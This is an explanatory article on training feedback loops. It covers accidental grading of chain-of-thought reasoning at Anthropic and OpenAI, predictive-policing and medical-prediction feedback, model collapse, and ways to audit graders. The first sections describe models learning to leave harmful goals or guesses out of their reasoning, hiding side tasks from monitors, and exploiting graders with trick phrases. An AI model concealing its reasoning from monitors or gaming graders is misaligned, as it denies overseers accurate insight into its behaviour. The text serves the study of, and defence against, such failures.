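Many recent models write reasoning text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read it, often with another model's help, to learn how the model arrived at its answer. While training one of its most advanced models, OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for cheating on coding tasks. According to *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's paper on the test, GPT-4o detected cheating much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the trained model's actions and outputs.

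This kind of check needs candid reasoning, and grading the reasoning can make it less candid. Suppose a model writes two equally poor sales reports, each with a guessed figure, but mentions the guess in only one chain of thought. A grader that sees only the reports gives both 0.4. A grader that also sees the reasoning might give 0.2 to the attempt that mentions the guess. Training on those scores then makes the model admit guesses less often, but it still guesses just as often.

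Training changes the chain of thought even if the grader never sees it, because the update applies to every token the model wrote. But the reasoning is then rewarded only for the answer it led to, so making it sound acceptable does not directly increase the reward.

Researchers disagree about how easily grading spoils the reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that the damage is not inevitable, because developers can also train a model to keep its reasoning informative. The paper proposes a reward for reasoning that makes the output easier to predict. With X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning, O for the output and Y for some property of the output that a monitor looks for, such as whether it contains a guess, the information splits into two parts:

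$$I(O;Z \mid X) = I(Y;Z \mid X) + I(O;Z \mid X,Y)$$

The left side is what the reasoning reveals about the output as a whole. The first term on the right is what it reveals about the guess, and the last term is what it reveals about everything else. A model can therefore earn a reward for the total by adding detail about everything except the guess. The paper acknowledges this gap. Its guarantee that no property becomes harder to monitor assumes that training never removes relevant information from the reasoning.

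### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic had a stated policy of leaving the model's chain of thought out of the reward. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on this text (Anthropic, 2025).

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported an exception. A technical error had caused the reward to depend on the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (individual rollouts). In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate number occurred late in training.

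Anthropic disclosed a much larger fault in its *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected partners. In about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, the reward code had access to the chain of thought. The fault was limited to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and technology problems. The same fault had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

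The 8% figure measures how often the code had access to the reasoning, not how often the reasoning changed the reward. The extra text would probably not affect a program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, but any of it might change a reward model's score. Anthropic reports that reward models had access to the reasoning in some cases, but gives no separate figure for them.

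The number of affected episodes is also a poor guide to the relative harm of the two faults. The smaller fault would affect fewer than 100 episodes in a million, and the larger about 80,000. But the smaller fault occurred mostly in requests about misuse, where a grader is more likely to object to something in the reasoning, and near the end of training, when little training remained to undo its effects.

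Anthropic does not know whether the larger fault significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the fault had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Its published tests don't settle the question. In one test, Anthropic instructs a model to carry out a hidden side task alongside its main one. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 26%. This drop is consistent with grading having made the reasoning less candid, but the two models differ in many other ways. Anthropic suggests that both models' failures to mention the side task may come from early training on the reasoning of older models, or from their habit of sometimes reasoning in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to see.

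Anthropic also tested for hidden codes by retraining the Opus 4.6 base model on 11,000 maths transcripts, with either the original chains of thought or paraphrases. If the original wording had carried a code that helped the model, paraphrasing would have destroyed it and lowered the results. The two versions performed about equally well. This is good evidence against a code in maths reasoning, but it does not show whether the model had become less willing to mention things, because a paraphrase cannot restore what the model never wrote down. The transcripts also came from a version of the model saved before training ended, although the smaller fault was concentrated in the later part of training.

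### OpenAI's scan

Soon after the April disclosure, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, sharply criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In the same article, the group praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its models' reasoning out of the reward, citing examples in which those models openly described an intention to misbehave.

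In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought, and used it to scan past training runs. The scan showed that some graders, which were language models that scored transcripts, had been reading the reasoning of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which discusses an early draft of OpenAI's post, the affected graders scored 1.5% of the samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

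| Disclosed | Models | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% for Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant | 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking |

OpenAI then looked for damage and found no clear sign of any. Giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores they gave. OpenAI also tested how well a monitor could detect the models' behaviour from their chain of thought, and the models' scores on this test stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

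OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded models' reasoning to find out how much grading it takes to change what a model writes. In all but one, the grading covered more samples than it had for any released model, but did not change the properties that OpenAI measured.

### Could a rare effect have escaped the tests?

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The rest was about effects too rare to show up in these measurements.

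The review gives a hypothetical example. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected samples, the model's reasoning mentions a harmful goal, such as gaining power, and that the grader lowers the reward in those samples and nowhere else. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing how it reasons. The average score on the monitoring test would stay the same, and so would nearly all of the grader's scores. The share of all samples involved would be

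$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.0015\% = 1.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

or 15 in every million. The review prints the result as 1.5e-4, which is ten times too high, and uses that number again later. The printed figure would be correct if the grader reacted to 1% of the affected samples, a rate that the review discusses elsewhere.

The slip makes the example look stronger than it is, but correcting it does not answer the objection, because the effect also depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have covered ten trillion tokens, which would make the corrected share 150 million tokens and the larger one 1.5 billion. The reviewer thinks that even this small fraction of OpenAI's training could exceed the total used in almost any published study of how quickly grading damages reasoning.

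Redwood Research also objected that the grader comparison could miss small effects. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and used the disagreement between differently worded versions of the graders without access as its baseline. If two of those graders disagree on 3% of samples because of wording, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could go unnoticed. Redwood Research would have preferred a measure of the average change in score caused by access to the reasoning, divided by the ordinary spread of the rewards.

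The reviewer estimates damage from such a measurement by assuming that weak pressure adds up proportionally. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the spread in rewards, then a million samples would do as much damage as 100 samples where it accounts for all of the spread. That assumption could fail if the training used GRPO, which magnifies small differences within a group. If eight equally good answers would all score 7, but the grader gives one of them a 6 because of a candid remark in its reasoning, that single point determines the whole update for the group, and the candid answer gets an advantage of about −2.65.

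The reviewer doubts that the hypothetical example happened, partly because OpenAI's staff, or models that search transcripts for anomalies, may have read enough samples to notice a harmful goal that appeared in one of every thousand. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had made the models hide harmful goals or similar warning signs. Even if it had, the models' reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, and the main loss would be early evidence that a model had acquired a bad goal.

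How reassuring the evidence is depends partly on how much one trusts OpenAI. Redwood Research found OpenAI's case very reasonable if the unpublished details support its account, but not at all convincing if one assumes OpenAI chose its evidence selectively. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing its post.

### Why it lasted across several models

The sign error in GPT-2 was obvious to anyone who read one or two outputs. Giving a grader access to the chain of thought is a harder fault to notice, because the model still solves its tasks, its reward still rises, and its reasoning still looks normal. If a monitor finds fewer worrying remarks in a new model's reasoning, the model may be behaving better or may have learned to leave such remarks out. Developers hope for this result, so they have little reason to look for a fault behind it.

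Anthropic's other checks were aimed at different problems. Before training, Anthropic examines its tasks for ways to earn the reward by cheating and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. During training, a monitor reads samples of the model's work, and in a test it flagged about 90% of known kinds of cheating. But a model can complete an office task honestly and earn a fair score while the reward code receives text it should not receive. In that case, these checks would find neither a task that rewards cheating nor a suspicious transcript.

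The timing was also bad for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February. That was less than three weeks after the company published its report on the smaller fault in Opus 4.6. Much of Mythos Preview's training had therefore probably taken place before the report came out.

Redwood Research argues that the smaller fault should still have prompted a wider search. It also counts an earlier case, in which graders saw Claude Opus 4's chain of thought, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. It speculates that many Anthropic teams were building training tasks in parallel, that each could make the mistake independently, and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. If so, correcting one team's code would leave the same error in another's. The group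 estimates that a few hours of reading what the graders actually received would have revealed the larger fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and that one person could have built a lasting safeguard in about two weeks.

The article does not treat these faults as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic relied little on its models' reasoning being candid when it argued they were safe, and Redwood Research believes the company takes more care with the parts of the argument that matter more. Anthropic writes that it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text gives a complete picture.

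OpenAI's main change was the automated scan, which can check new training runs as well as old ones. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that the scan will reliably prevent this particular mistake at OpenAI. Anthropic acknowledged that it made errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview, and that the standard of rigour they reflected would be insufficient for more capable models. It describes no specific new safeguard in its disclosure of the larger fault, though it says in a footnote that it removed some content there to protect its intellectual property.

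Correcting the code does not repair models already trained with it. Both companies train some new models partly on text written by older ones, so a model that learned to leave things out of its reasoning could pass the habit on after the fault is fixed. Anthropic traces one such influence back to early models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research points out that rewards for the final answer can also change the reasoning that comes before it. The reviewer thinks that this effect and the inheritance from older models may each matter more than the accidental grading did. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also lists accidental grading as only one of several threats, and adds evidence from its own experiments that a badly specified reward can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

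## Police patrol forecasts trained on the records they create

The faults in reward code at OpenAI and Anthropic began with programming mistakes. Police patrol forecasts can go wrong even when the code works as intended and every record is accurate, because the forecast affects which crimes police record.

Some police departments use software that predicts where crime is most likely on the next shift. Commanders send officers there, the officers record the offences they see, and the software trains on those records before making its next forecast. Offences elsewhere are recorded only if somebody reports them. The rest never reach the log, whereas a missing purchase in advertising usually does eventually. The records, which are meant to measure crime, therefore also reflect where officers have been looking.

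### The Oakland simulation

PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of this software, published an algorithm based on models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It predicts the crime rate in each area as

$$\text{background rate} + \sum_{\text{past crimes}} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega \times \text{time since the crime}}$$

Each recorded crime raises the forecast for its area by an amount set by θ, and this effect fades at a rate set by ω. The forecast rises whether the new record reflects more crime or more officers.

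Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the algorithm to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with an artificial population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

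The researchers ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have picked each part of the city for extra patrols. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

Here the algorithm reproduced an existing bias without any feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to its training data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest then grew larger than in the original run.

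Nobody had measured the 20%. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, notes that the study didn't use PredPol's actual predictions. HRDAG, the researchers' organisation, argues in its reply, *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that the loop would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong, because extra records from targeted areas would distort even a representative log. That is correct, but the size of the distortion still depends on the assumed 20%.

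The comparison with the health survey revealed the mismatch because patrols don't determine who answers a survey. No one knows how long such a loop has run unnoticed in a real police department. According to The Markup, few independent reviews exist because the companies have not released their raw data.

### Two areas in an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day, the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. In the simplest version, residents report nothing, and the officer's chance of finding a crime equals the area's true crime rate.

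Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The share of patrols going to A eventually settles, but every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. Starting with ten balls of each colour makes such extremes unlikely, though A's final share still has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Early chance differences persist because each area produces records in proportion to the patrols it receives, so the records always seem to justify the current split.

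Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. With n for the number of balls and λ for the crime rate, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

$$\frac{n_B \lambda_B}{n_A \lambda_A + n_B \lambda_B}$$

If B has 60% of the balls, it gets 62.3% of the new ones on average. Its share of new balls is always higher than its share of the old ones, so its share of all the balls tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share is certain to approach 100%, however small the difference in crime rates.

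For simplicity, each forecast in the table uses only the previous round's records. The table starts with 1,000 patrols split evenly and shows the average result.

| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
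| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

The even patrols in round 1 allowed a fair comparison, so the split in round 2 exactly matches B's true share of the crime, which is 11/21, or 52.4%. After that, B gets more patrols and each patrol there records slightly more crime than one in A, so the ratio of B's records to A's grows by another 10% every round.

The speed depends on how long the software keeps its records. If it kept all of them, B's total would grow roughly as A's total to the power of 1.1. To get from an even split to 90% of patrols in B, A's records would have to multiply by 9 to the power of 10, or about 3.5 billion. When the software keeps records for a long time and crime rates are nearly equal, the records the police started with matter far more than which area would eventually get most of the patrols.

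Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with figures from the Oakland study, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They compared the two areas with the most police records. The first started with 609 balls and had an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day; the second started with 379 balls and had an estimated 2.82. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first area, although it had only 56.7% of the two areas' estimated drug incidents.

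### Correcting for where officers were sent

The proposed correction randomly discards some of the crimes that officers find. It keeps each one with a probability equal to the chance that the officer would have gone to the other area. If police go to area A 90% of the time, the correction drops 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in area B.

Applied in round 25 of the example, it works as follows.

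| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 92 | 908 |
| Crimes found | 9.2 | 99.9 |
| Share kept | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| Records kept | 8.4 | 9.2 |

Before rounding, the records that remain are in the ratio of 10 to 11, so the next forecast sends 52.4% of patrols to B. If a is the share of patrols in A, the average number of records kept per patrol is

$$\text{A: } a\,\lambda_A\,(1-a) \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-a)\,\lambda_B\,a$$

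Both contain the factor a(1 − a), which cancels in the ratio and leaves only the crime rates. Discarding data here cancels the effect of the system's own choice, unlike at Cursor, where discarding tool calls let the model avoid a penalty.

This method leaves 84% of the records in this round unused, which makes the forecast noisier. Dividing each area's count by its share of patrols avoids this. In round 25, 9.2/0.092 gives 100 and 99.9/0.908 gives 110, again a ratio of 10 to 11. Survey statisticians have used such weights since the 1950s.

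The researchers tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm by filtering the records it received, without changing the algorithm. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely and did not settle at the true ratio. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around it.

The correction works only if every area has some chance of being patrolled. If the software always sends officers to the highest-ranked areas, the others produce no discoveries to reweight. The police also have to know each area's chance of being patrolled, which is difficult if officers choose their own routes.

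The correction also assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to the true rate. If they record every offence they find in B but only half of those they find in A, the corrected forecast will settle at a B-to-A ratio of 11 to 5, giving B 69% of patrols instead of 52%. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail without this assumption, and that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime.

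### Reports from residents

When a resident calls the police about a burglary, the call creates a record whether or not a patrol was nearby. Ensign and colleagues add such reports to the urn and derive a formula for the split it settles at. The table applies the formula to the areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%, assuming that residents report crime in proportion to the true rates.

| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Patrols in B in the long run |
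|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 52.4% |

Giving reports even a small weight prevents the forecasts from sending every patrol to one area. With equal weights, the first of the two Oakland areas would get 59.9% of patrols, compared with the correct 56.7%. Reports may help less in practice. In the simulations with PredPol's more complicated algorithm, the forecasts seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports, until the researchers applied the correction to the crimes that officers had discovered.

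Reports can have their own bias, since people who distrust the police may not call them. Reports also cover some crimes much better than others. A burglary usually has a victim who wants it recorded, while police mostly learn of drug possession when an officer finds it. The loop is therefore likely to be strong for the type of crime used in the Oakland study.

### The Los Angeles trial

In a field trial in Los Angeles, the forecasts used mostly reported crimes. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) first described the trial, along with another in Kent, England. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later examined the arrests. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm they were evaluating.

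The trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, for 167 to 239 days in each. Every day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm and a human analyst each prepared a map for burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and a random draw determined which one the officers got. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map.

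The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division were also about the same. But the algorithm's maps led to nearly twice as many arrests inside the target boxes.

| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
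|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's boxes also had two to three times as much reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were significantly lower in Foothill and not significantly different elsewhere.

These results are evidence against the claim that the algorithm made arrests more biased than the analysts' plans did. They do not show that either kind of plan was fair, because both could have reproduced the same earlier bias, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. Arrests were only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public, so the study could have missed a change in stops and searches. The comparison inside the boxes used about 500 arrests, too few to rule out a moderate shift in the ethnic mix of those arrested.

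The trial also provides little evidence about runaway feedback, because the arrests were not used in the forecasts. And because the two plans alternated at random within the same divisions, any effect of earlier patrols on later crime records could have influenced both plans. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests or crimes that officers have more discretion to pursue.

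### Medical warnings that prevent what they predict

In the urn model, patrols record crime but don't prevent it. In Los Angeles, crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's patrols and 3.5% with the analysts', though the estimates were too imprecise to show which plan worked better. If patrols deter crime, the forecast changes both the crime it predicts and the record of that crime. Researchers call such predictions *performative*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys them, taking its main examples from medicine.

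Suppose 100 hospital patients show the same warning signs and 40 of them would die with ordinary care. A model flags all 100, and extra treatment saves 10. The records now show 30 deaths, so the next model learns a risk of 30%. The risk with ordinary care is still 40%, but patients with these signs may now get fewer warnings and less of the extra treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success. Patrol records strengthen the forecast that produced them, whereas here successful treatment after a correct warning makes the warning look wrong.

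Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with real intensive-care records. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths, and applied it to the next. They then changed 5% of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if doctors had acted on the warnings, and retrained the model. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors the model correctly left unflagged fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a news report on the published version, gives the relative loss in this share as 9% to 39%.

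Prevented deaths may not explain the whole drop, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients correctly rated as safe would die of neglect. If 100 of 1,000 patients would normally die, the model flags 90 of them, and the warnings save 4 or 5. The model also correctly rates about 396 of the other 900 as safe, and about 4 of them die of neglect. The two assumptions therefore change similar numbers of labels. The extra deaths occur among patients who looked safe, which probably makes them especially misleading as training data for the next model.

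A hospital may retrain a model that doesn't need it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy stayed constant while its warnings led to more treatment. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of adverse outcomes that the model caught was about 40% below its true value. Retraining in response to this apparent decline would train the next model on outcomes that treatment had altered.

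Some medical predictions do reinforce themselves. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure. The hospital reserves a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without it and die. The retrained model then predicts 0%. Even if better technology could now save such patients, the records would contain no evidence of it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* warns that a model can do this kind of harm and still be accurate after deployment.

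The problem also arises outside simulations. Scottish family doctors can see an official score for each patient's risk of emergency admission and may act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* discusses this as a difficulty for the score's next version.

One remedy is to withhold the score for a random group of patients and train the next model on their outcomes. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that these patients lose any benefit of the score, but *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that the alternatives make the score less accurate for everyone. It recommends a group large enough to train an accurate model but no larger.

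Developers can also test beforehand whether predictions affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the results. By their formula, detecting a drop in the death rate from 40% to 30% takes about 175 patients per group, and a test of that size would still miss the effect about half the time. Detecting a drop from 11% to 10% would take about 7,200 patients per group. Giving doctors random predictions about seriously ill patients would also be hard to justify.

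### Language models trained on model-written text

Language models can enter a similar loop when developers train them on text from earlier models. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 uses a certain rare phrase, and a model that has learned this rate exactly generates 1,000 sentences, which are the only training text for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. If none does, the successor cannot learn it, and neither can later models trained only on the successor's output. Likewise, an area that loses all its balls in the patrol urn never gets another visit.

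Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that language models lose quality over successive rounds of training on text from earlier models. Keeping 10% of the original human-written data in each round greatly reduced the damage. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that performance kept deteriorating when each generation's text replaced the previous data, but not when it was added to all the earlier data, including the original. Original text helps because no later model influenced it. Old crime records don't offer the same protection, since earlier patrols already determined what went into them.

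## How to detect stale or corrupted feedback

Training usually raises the measured reward whether or not the reward is right, so engineers have to look elsewhere for faults. Each check covers only part of the problem, such as whether the feedback is fresh or whether the grader is right. No single check would have caught both the sales missing from an advertiser's log and the graders that read Claude's chain of thought.

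### Is the feedback fresh?

The number to watch for late labels is the share that arrive within a fixed time. An advertiser can take each week's clicks, wait for the 30-day purchase window to close, and calculate what share of the purchases came within a day of the click. If this share falls from 50% in March to 40% in April, importance weights set in March will make the model underestimate sales.

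This check takes 30 days. Tracking the share of first-day purchases made in the first hour takes only one day, but misses changes that affect only slow buyers. If the system records which labels are outstanding, as with ratings that annotators haven't returned, engineers can track the share still pending and the age of the oldest.

For a language model, the training software can label each token with the model version that generated it, since one answer may span several versions. The average lag alone is a poor warning sign because it doesn't show how old the oldest answers in each cycle are, and it doesn't account for the learning rate. The interval between copies multiplied by the learning rate is a better measure, and it separated stable from unstable runs in experiments by Song and colleagues.

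The effective sample size measures the mismatch more directly. Huang and colleagues divide it by the number of answers in the batch. Even fresh answers can give a ratio below 1, so they compare the result with the ratio from the first step of an on-policy run, when the data is fresh. The variance of an update is roughly inversely proportional to the effective sample size, so if the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the standard error of the update roughly doubles. In Huang and colleagues' failed runs, the ratio fell before the reward did. Engineers should calculate the effective sample size before clipping the weights, because clipping makes them look more equal than they are.

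The cosine between successive gradients is less useful. In Song and colleagues' experiments, it gave only a late warning near the stability limit. It also rose temporarily early in some stable runs, so it can cause false alarms. Their theory suggests that a low value is weak evidence of stability, because the cosine depends mostly on the parameters with the noisiest gradients, whereas the optimizer rescales the update for every parameter. A group of parameters with less noisy gradients can therefore drift steadily and barely affect the cosine.

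You can't detect a wrong grade from any of these numbers. If the code reverses the sign of the reward on fresh answers, the lag is still zero and the effective sample size normal.

### Is the grader right?

To find out, engineers draw a random sample of the learner's current outputs, have a more trusted grader score them again, and compare the two sets of scores. This gives the ordinary grader's true-positive and false-positive rates (TPR and FPR) and the difference between them, J. If the sample contains R right and W wrong answers, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

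$$J \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{R} + \frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{W}}$$

The table shows invented results for 400 answers from the start of training and 400 from the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 180 of 200 | 323 of 340 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 of 200 | 27 of 60 |
| Agreement with the trusted grader | 87.5% | 89% |
| J | 0.75 | 0.50 |
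| 95% interval for J | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 0.63 |

Agreement rose slightly because the model now gives fewer wrong answers, even though the grader had become much worse at recognizing them. J fell by 0.25, give or take 0.14, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The next step is to read the 27 wrong answers that the grader accepted. If 20 of them open with the same phrase, the model has probably found a phrase that makes the grader accept wrong answers.

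It is better to sample one answer per problem than whole groups of answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. With that correlation, 400 answers from 50 problems contain about as much information as 85 independent ones, so the interval in the table would be far too narrow.

A sample with no grading errors can also miss a rare input that triggers one. If a grader rejects all 200 wrong answers in a sample, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%. An exploitable error can start out much rarer than that, so engineers should repeat the check during training.

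Some systems re-score answers continuously. Gupta and Joshi describe a method in which a small verifier model re-scores about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. This estimates the checker's false-negative rate, but it can't find false positives because it doesn't re-score accepted answers.

Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of feedback quality. In one study of training on majority votes, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority and so rarely earned a reward. In another study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse, and judges with 92% or more improved it. Between these levels, accuracy predicts the result less well, and Gupta and Joshi also report cases in which a less accurate grader trained a better model.

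A rise in wrong feedback can be easier to see in newly rewarded behaviour than in an average over all criteria, where the many unchanged verdicts dilute it. When researchers trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

Engineers can also test a model-based grader with answers that should never pass, such as an empty response or a single colon. This test takes little effort, but rejecting every answer on a fixed list is weak evidence that a grader is reliable. After researchers trained graders to reject the tricks they had found, a new search found other tricks that the graders accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

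Finding errors is most useful when it shows what to fix. In one programming study, an audit of 16 sampled programs per task predicted which tests would reward wrong code. Fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those false positives.

### Checking human raters

A company can test its raters by including comparisons in their ordinary work for which it already knows the better answer. Suppose each rater gets 20 such items and passes with at least 15 right. Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of passing, while someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 1% chance of failing. This catches careless raters and those who have misunderstood the instructions.

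It catches a shared mistake only if the person who wrote the items anticipated it. For example, an item with a broken web link would have exposed the Anthropic annotators' preference for answers with such links.

The company can also give the same item to two raters and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement looks too good when one verdict is common. If two raters each accept 80% of answers, they will agree 68% of the time even if their choices are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

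$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If two raters agree 84% of the time and would agree 68% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5, which means they achieve half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa may fall because the raters have become careless or because the model has improved and its answers are harder to tell apart. Known-answer items of constant difficulty help distinguish these causes. High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since raters who all enjoy flattery will agree with each other.

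### Is the grader seeing the right inputs?

A grader can give reasonable scores and still receive text it should not have. To find this kind of fault, engineers save the exact input to the grader and read a random sample. If a fault affects a share q of episodes, the chance that n samples include at least one affected episode is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Redwood Research suggests reading 100 samples, which would probably have exposed the larger of Anthropic's two chain-of-thought faults but not the smaller.

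| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

These figures assume that the reader recognizes the fault. Redwood Research notes that someone must first tell the auditor that the chain of thought shouldn't be there. If a fault affects 8% of episodes, an auditor who misses half the cases still has a 98% chance of finding it in 100 samples.

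Choosing samples deliberately helps find rarer faults. If a coding error affects every episode of one type of task, reading one input from each type will find it, however rare the type is. With 500 types, this takes 500 readings instead of 30,000. This method can miss an error that depends on something else, such as the length of a conversation. Redwood Research also suggests concentrating some of the audit on the parts of training that influence the model most, such as the end. Before a company's first large run, engineers may not have a representative set of tasks to sample, so an audit may come too late for that model but in time for the next one.

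A *perturbation test* automatically checks whether a grader uses a field that should not affect the score, such as the chain of thought. A program changes only that field in a finished episode, then sends the original and changed versions to the grader. If the grader is a fixed rule, any change in the score proves that it uses the field. A language model may give different scores to identical text, so the program also scores the original several times to measure this variation.

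Detecting small effects requires many comparisons. If repeated scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, it takes about 1,600 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.1 points. In its review of OpenAI's investigation, Redwood Research considers a grader that lowers its score by one point in 1% of cases. This shifts the average by only 0.01 points, so detecting it would take about 157,000 pairs.

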